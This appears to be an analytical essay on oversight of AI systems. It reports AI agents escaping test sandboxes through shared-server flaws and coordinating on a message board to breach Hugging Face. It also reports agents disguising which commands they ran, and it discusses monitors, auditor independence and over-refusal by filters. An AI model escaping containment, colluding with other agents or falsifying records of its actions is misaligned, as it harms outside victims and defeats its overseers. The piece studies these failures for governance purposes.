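OpenAI's assumption about containment failed most obviously. The company had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. All the sandboxes depended on this server, and many used the same login for it. One weak point therefore defeated both the separation between agents and the barrier to the internet, an example of several safeguards failing from a shared cause.

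Judgements of propensity were also wrong, or at least did not apply to this setting. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent, which led it to try riskier and riskier methods when a task was impossible.

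OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. An overseer who relied on the model's behavior in ChatGPT would have underestimated its attack rate in a hacking test by a similar factor. Inferring ChatGPT's behavior from a hacking test can also lead to error, so the July breach doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves for its users.

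The estimate of capability also needs correction, because a test that scores agents one at a time can't measure what they can do as a group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

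Monitoring failed because OpenAI hadn't switched it on for these tests, although the company used automated monitors to read the models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal programming work. OpenAI had to switch off refusals to elicit the models' capabilities properly, but monitors that only observed the models would have affected the scores much less.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors would detect new incidents, because during the investigation the company improved them at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this one. A fair test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

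In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent also made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software, not people, but a person who reviewed only the recorded commands could have been deceived too. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning.

### Ten weeks of warnings

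On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and ten weeks after an agent left the first message. Its staff had received several warnings in between.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not learn how serious this was |
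| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and staff traced this to ExploitGym and a message board | The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and staff found that somebody had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, repaired it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
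| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory logins | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and found stolen Hugging Face logins the next day |

Hugging Face found and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also shows. The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins that OpenAI found, and had come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation. But OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's internal systems, not from Hugging Face's announcement. Without the announcement, OpenAI might still have discovered the agents' behaviour, but perhaps not that Hugging Face was the victim.

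Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. This is fair, but the signs were less obvious at the time than they look in a table. Judging the decision of 27 June would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Even if 49 in 50 had, stopping the test may still have been the better choice, because a delayed test does far less harm than a breach. The staff also had more evidence than the alert alone, because they already knew about the message board.

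The failure on 27 June was partly one of judgement. People had the information and considered it harmless, so a better detector would not have helped them. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Anthropic's policy did for Claude Opus 4, but it will also stop some harmless tests.

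### What an investigator had expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, afterwards listed five mistaken expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several others. She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, and that the agents wanted to steal answers. She had not expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the group or to put so much effort into falsifying their records.

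Cotra works at METR, which warned of small rogue deployments two months before the breach. An expert can evidently be right to expect trouble but wrong about the form it will take, and that error can lead to the wrong safeguards. Somebody who expected a lone agent to steal answers would have guarded the answers, which the agents had already obtained, and might have ignored the messages.

She wrote her list after she knew the facts and chose what to include, so it is not a scored forecast. She also predicts that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. This too will be hard to check, because it concerns what agents could do and would not be proved wrong if no agent did it.

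OpenAI also limited the outside team's investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence about the earlier warnings and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems comes from OpenAI.

### Misconfigured tests and government websites

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured. The earliest of these tests took place in April, about three months before the disclosure. Containment failed here too, but OpenAI's agents had to discover unknown flaws to get out, whereas a configuration mistake can leave a way out from the start.

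These breaches are weaker evidence about propensity. A model instructed to hack a simulated company may attack a real one that it misidentifies as part of the test. In that case, the developer misjudged the test environment more than it misjudged the model. The harm to the victim is still the same, so a developer that underestimates its own mistakes will underestimate the threat.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The sites reportedly included a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reportedly noticed only after a delay. If the allegation is right, containment and monitoring had both failed at least ten days before the attack on Hugging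 Face. An overseer who learned of one breach promptly could have stopped similar tests before the next.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to run its tests. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

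According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected to the way Bonta presents the problem, saying that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

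Both positions can be partly true. If every laboratory has seen its agents break out of tests, an attack like the one in July was easier to foresee. But "foreseeable" can mean that OpenAI should have expected some agent to escape, or that it should have expected this particular attack. The warnings of May and June support the first claim quite well. Cotra's surprise counts against the second, although she lacked information that some of OpenAI's staff had.

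In the suit, Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure would be important if a court confirms it, but these are self-reported cases, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and "lost control" could cover anything from a forbidden web search to a break-in. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing the number of test runs. Eighty cases in a thousand runs would mean that containment was unreliable, while 80 in ten million would mean that it nearly always worked but that OpenAI runs enough tests for rare failures to happen often.

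### Why incidents reveal only one kind of error

In every incident described so far, someone had underestimated a threat. These cases don't show that overseers usually underestimate threats, because overestimates are less likely to be recorded. An underestimate can lead to an incident with a victim, an investigation and news reports, whereas an overestimate usually leads only to an unneeded safeguard, with no incident to investigate or report.

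Suppose overseers have made 20 estimates that were too low and 20 that were too high. If 30% of the low ones lead to an incident and researchers expose 5% of the high ones, six underestimates and one overestimate become known. Someone who counted the known cases would conclude that underestimates are six times as common, although the two are equally common.

Known incidents aren't a fair sample of underestimates either. The victim of the most famous one noticed it, investigated and published its findings within days. If Bonta's figure is right, many other cases remained inside OpenAI. An agent that leaves its sandbox and does nothing conspicuous may never be counted.

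This selection can also distort policy. After each incident a company adds monitoring or restrictions, as OpenAI did in August, and these may well be justified. But no comparable event prompts a company to remove a safeguard, so precautions can build up even if some were mistakes. That bias may be tolerable, since a needless safeguard often does much less harm than a missing one.

The export controls of June 2026 may reflect an overestimate, and unusually, there is plenty of evidence to check. This is because the order cost Anthropic money, which gave the company a motive to test the government's reasons, and it had the models and staff to do so. When a developer restricts its own model, no opponent has the same motive and means. Users may complain about refusals, but they can't test what the model would do without its safeguards.

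### How to expose a false alarm

Someone therefore has to look for false alarms deliberately. The quickest method is to ask weaker or unprotected models for the same help, as Anthropic did in June. If they provide it, restricting the stronger model prevents little harm. The comparison covers only the help someone thought to request, so it is better evidence that a particular jailbreak is harmless than that a whole model is.

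Trials without safeguards can test the broader claim behind a High rating in biology, which is that the model would give novices meaningful help. A large enough trial could show that it doesn't, but the Active Site trial was too small to settle this for the models of 2025. Developers could state in advance how small an effect would lead them to relax a safeguard. When Anthropic announced that it was adopting ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but it didn't specify a result or date that would trigger this.

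Developers could also have specialists examine a random sample of the requests that a filter blocks. If only five in 1,000 would really have helped somebody with bad intentions if answered, the filter stops 199 harmless requests for every dangerous one. That ratio might be acceptable for questions about a pathogen, but hardly for routine programming. The sample leaves out people who never asked because they expected a refusal, so it may understate what the filter achieves.

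Open-weight models usually match a restricted model within months, which provides a natural experiment. If the restricted abilities were dangerous, harm should increase around then. Ransomware and fraud happen constantly, so police and insurers might see an increase within a year, although they would have trouble separating it from other changes in crime.

Comparing risk classifications with incidents is almost useless for epidemics, because a year without an epidemic is by far the most likely outcome whether or not the AI system helps people trying to cause one. An overseer who wants to know whether a biological safeguard was necessary will have to rely on trials.

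## Incentives, access and independence of the assessors

The people who test AI systems and investigate incidents can gain or lose by what they report. A developer's safety team works for a company that wants to sell its model, and outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see anything that ordinary customers can't. There seems to be no experiment on how such interests change threat estimates for AI, but there is a good one on pollution auditors, whose position was much like that of an evaluator hired by a developer.

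### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the ordinary system, a plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

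The auditors' reports were often false. Engineers measured the same pollutants again soon afterwards and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when 59% actually did.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the fee also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate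 quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell from 29% to about 6%. Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully for plants in the new system than for their ordinary clients, so the improvement did not come from auditors becoming more honest in general. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

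Gujarat already had safeguards against dishonest auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could ban those who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules evidently achieved little while each plant still chose and paid its own auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could have secretly paid its assigned auditor for a better report. Without random assignment, auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency. Back-checks were a stronger deterrent to auditors who falsified many readings. Each reading had a one in five chance of being repeated, so an auditor who falsified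 ten would have had about an 89% chance that engineers repeated at least one of them.

The problem also appears outside Indian factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

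### Two opposite errors about Iraq

Gujarat's auditors were under pressure to underreport pollution. Intelligence analysts can be under pressure to understate or overstate a threat, and American analysts have both underestimated and overestimated the threat from Iraq.

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. After the war, inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly by an old electromagnetic method that analysts had mostly overlooked. In October 2002, the agencies made the opposite mistake in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no significant stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

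A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb argued in 2005 that the first error had contributed to the second. Analysts were shaken by what they had missed and determined not to miss it again, so they tended to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of hidden weapons. For example, most agencies concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought that the tubes were more suitable for rockets.

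It is plausible that fear of repeating an error pushes people towards the opposite one, but two cases can't establish it. Analysts had other reasons to suspect Iraq, which had deceived inspectors before and had kept them out since 1998. An important source on biological weapons had also made up his story. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the estimate's nuclear conclusion, although its analysts knew about the mistake of 1991 as well as anyone.

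A small calculation shows how blame could affect a report even if it leaves the analyst's private estimate unchanged. Let *M* be the blame for missing a real danger, *F* the blame for a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Raising the alarm brings an expected blame of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent brings *p* × *M*. An analyst who wants to avoid blame will therefore raise the alarm when

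*p > F / (F + M)*

If missing a danger brings 50 times as much blame as a false alarm, an analyst who wants to minimize blame will raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. If it brings only twice as much, the threshold is 33%. So if two analysts facing these different incentives both estimate a 10% chance, only the first will raise the alarm. Analysts can avoid part of this problem by reporting the probability and leaving the decision to someone else.

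### Pressures towards low estimates

A high risk rating may delay an AI developer's release, restrict who can buy the model, or require safeguards that annoy customers. In other dangerous industries, internal auditors and senior risk officers are supposed to keep such commercial concerns from influencing safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve AI companies and gave seven of them a score of zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several companies measure their own risk partly against what competitors do, so if one of them lowers its standards, the others may follow.

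These scores are evidence that safety teams have little protection from commercial pressure, but not that the pressure has lowered any particular rating. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the companies had written down, so a company may have better protections than its score indicates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rated models as more dangerous than the evidence required, and have delayed work even though this put them at some disadvantage.

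Outside evaluators depend on the developer because it controls what they can see. For METR's May 2026 report on rogue agents, the four participating companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An evaluator that hopes to repeat such an exercise has a reason not to annoy the companies, even if nobody pays it.

It is not known whether this has ever softened a published finding. Readers without access to the same material can't tell a softened report from one by assessors who found little. At least one evaluator did not hold back. Apollo Research publicly criticised OpenAI in December 2026 while its staff were partway through an assessment there.

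To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo Research also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. This covers an employee who owns shares, but not Apollo's own need for future access.

### Pressures towards high estimates

Fear of blame is the best-supported pressure towards high estimates, although the evidence comes from intelligence work. The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit could make safety teams more alarmist than they were in the spring of 2026, if the commission was right about Iraq. If the teams' estimates had been too low, the two events could instead make them more accurate. An outsider who sees a company issue more warnings after an incident can't easily tell which has happened.

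Money and publicity may have a similar effect. A non-profit that exists to reduce the dangers of AI probably finds it easier to raise funds when the dangers look large. Some evaluators also sell protection, such as Apollo, which offers a monitoring product called Watcher. A developer can benefit from calling its own model dangerous, because customers may take this as a sign that the model is capable. But the developer has to pay for the safeguards and may have to restrict sales, so the publicity would have to be worth a lot.

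All this is also conjecture, and some evidence goes against it. METR's trial with programmers and Active Site's with novices both made AI look less dangerous than many people had expected. These results don't rule out a bias, because an evaluator can publish reassuring results and still choose to study the most alarming questions.

Researchers could look for these biases the way Strobl and Xia did, by having several groups rate the threat from the same model using the same evidence. Some groups would depend on the model's developer and others would not. If groups that depended more on the developer gave lower ratings, that would be evidence that dependence pushes estimates down.

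### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to embed their staff in the company as assessors. The assessments treat the model itself as the adversary. They should show whether OpenAI's models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether the company would detect it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the projects whose size is public, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce and METR will look at more limited questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for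 its answers. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview and can withhold some information |
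| METR | Look for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Terms vague; main audience is OpenAI |

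OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce or its staff, but it covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can refuse it over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. If Transluce wants more access during the project, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce intends to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

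OpenAI can also ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. In Apollo's case this includes evidence for its conclusions, though OpenAI cannot have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the deletions affect its conclusions. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see the material withheld from the public.

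The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep the most revealing kind of evidence out of a report, such as an engineer's admission that the team ignored an alert. Even if Apollo disclosed the refusal, readers probably wouldn't learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

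Together, the terms let the assessors publish an unfavourable conclusion, but not always the evidence needed to prove it. This is much better than a secret report, but readers may still have to decide whether to trust the assessor or the company, which an audit should make unnecessary.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts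 Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one METR will carry out. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR said in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

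OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. These are fair reasons for starting with a small pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised more. OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi observes, linked the agreements to a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

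The four projects' narrow scope may matter more than the missing Slack account, since none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. The Hugging Face breach involved failures to follow such procedures, as staff dismissed an alert and the company had left its monitors off. An assessor who studied only the models could have found that the agents tend to break rules but missed why nobody stopped them.

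The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research director, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, as well as to transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side has publicly identified a particular request that OpenAI refused.

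The effect of the restriction depends on where misbehaviour is likely to occur. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has tried to subvert its controls at one of five stages of development, each equally likely. An assessor who examines one stage perfectly and finds nothing should lower the estimate only to about 8%. If the examined stage accounts for four fifths of the original chance, the estimate falls to about 2%. OpenAI could therefore defend a narrow assessment by showing that most of the danger lies in the largest training run. Apollo's plan also covers safety tests and internal use, which suggests otherwise.

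Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it reached no conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway and called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Refusing would have left outsiders with no information. But OpenAI can now say that Apollo is assessing its models, and people who don't read the terms may find that more reassuring than they should.

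### Apollo's principles and Anthropic's plan

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, for three reasons. They used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but a model can do serious damage inside the company long before then, as OpenAI's agents did. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by testing the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

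Anthropic's plan, as described, is closer to these principles. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, along with the right to publish. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep the right to remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The two companies hardly differ on redaction. The main difference is how much the evaluators would see, but Amodei's essay describes an intention while OpenAI's critics are judging detailed terms, and Altman's promise also sounded generous before anyone had to negotiate it.

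Some auditors doubt the whole approach. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has already undermined the audit. He also worries that auditors who have a desk in the office and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

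Evaluators are therefore asking for the close contact with developers that could compromise their independence. Chiodo himself insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets nothing done. Keeping a distance can also weaken an investigation. For example, the outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had so much material and so little time that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

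The Gujarat experiment is mildly encouraging. Psychologists had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client, but better incentives made the same audit firms much more truthful. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Four months in an office could create stronger loyalties, which a company could try to limit by rotating the assessors.

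### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement carried by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that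 OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him denying that he ever shared the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's leaders, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

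OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their letter. It declined to give details, saying it keeps employment matters private.

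An outsider can't decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say nobody showed it to them. They could be unaware of what OpenAI found, or OpenAI could be using a real but minor violation as an excuse. Korbak also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from its work with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, although it was narrower than METR wanted.

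The effect on assessors may not depend on who is right. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR, and doesn't know what they did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved employees might help with this, because people on it know they have permission to talk, but it doesn't help someone who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list.

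### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most existing and proposed rules on AI audits let the developer choose its auditor, much as Gujarat let firms choose theirs before the experiment. The EU's code of practice makes outside evaluation more common by asking developers of the most capable models to appoint qualified independent evaluators, but those evaluators still have an incentive to please the developers who appoint them. Developers are exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

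California's legislators have considered two other approaches. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that obtained it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm, which is a real incentive to accept an audit. However, several approved bodies would have competed for the same few customers, giving lenient ones an advantage. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a bad certifier, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power to ban dishonest auditors, and it had little effect until somebody began to repeat the measurements.

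AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to register with the state and let anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor. Registration helps to exclude unqualified people, but Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and the bill wouldn't have changed who hires the auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker as law because it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Associated Press reported that its six signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting this commitment. It chose the assessors, negotiated the scope with each of them and can approve or reject some of their staff. OpenAI therefore has almost as much control over its assessors as the plants in the ordinary Gujarat system had over their auditors.

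OpenAI has done better on payment, at least with Transluce, which takes no fee and so lacks the most obvious reason to please its client. But Transluce still wants access next year, much as a Gujarati auditor who did poor work wanted the next year's fee. OpenAI and Transluce already plan a longer assessment in early 2027, and its details will still need to be settled when the first report comes out.

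None of these schemes includes anything like back-checks or pay for accuracy. Transluce's promise to list what OpenAI refused is useful, but the list can show only the gaps that Transluce knows about. A closer copy of the Gujarat system would collect a fee from every large developer into a common fund and let a regulator assign the evaluators. A state institute such as AISI or CAISI would repeat a random share of the evaluators' tests without warning, and evaluators whose results held up would get more work.

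AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Readers could use these levels to judge how thorough an audit was. The levels would be more useful if they also depended on who chose the auditor.

### What does not carry over from Gujarat

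The back-checks worked because a second engineer could put the same instrument in the same chimney about ten days later. No instrument can measure the probability that an AI model will help to start an epidemic. A second team could repeat only the tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards, so back-checks would not check the least certain parts of an estimate.

Two honest teams can run the same test and get different results. Developers change their models often, so the second team would need an exact copy of the version that the first one tested. The tester's identity may also affect the results. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and were more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. A regulator who cut one team's pay because of such a difference would be punishing it for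 the model's behaviour.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the first year, each qualified to audit any of the plants. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and their expertise differs, so random assignment might send interpretability researchers to judge a biological risk. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse. Even without random assignment, a regulator could choose the evaluator, which would stop the developer from picking a lenient one.

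Access is a larger obstacle. Unlike an auditor at a factory, who can see the chimney, an evaluator sees only what the developer shows. A regulator could order a developer to use a certain evaluator, but the order would achieve little if the developer could withhold the important records. A law would have to specify what assessors may see and whom they may question. Evaluators can, however, benefit from keeping their own tests secret. MINT Research describes a privately run benchmark whose questions Google can't see, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the test.

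Rewarding accuracy by paying evaluators more when a second team gets the same result might also encourage them to run standard tests that are easy to repeat. An unusual failure, like agents using a software server as a message board, is hard to find and may be hard to reproduce. Evaluators would need a separate reward for finding problems nobody had thought to look for.

Finally, truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it often punished violations. OpenAI faces no similar threat over the reports that Apollo and Transluce will publish about it. The company may respond to bad publicity or its own board, but if it doesn't, even an accurate report won't reduce the danger.
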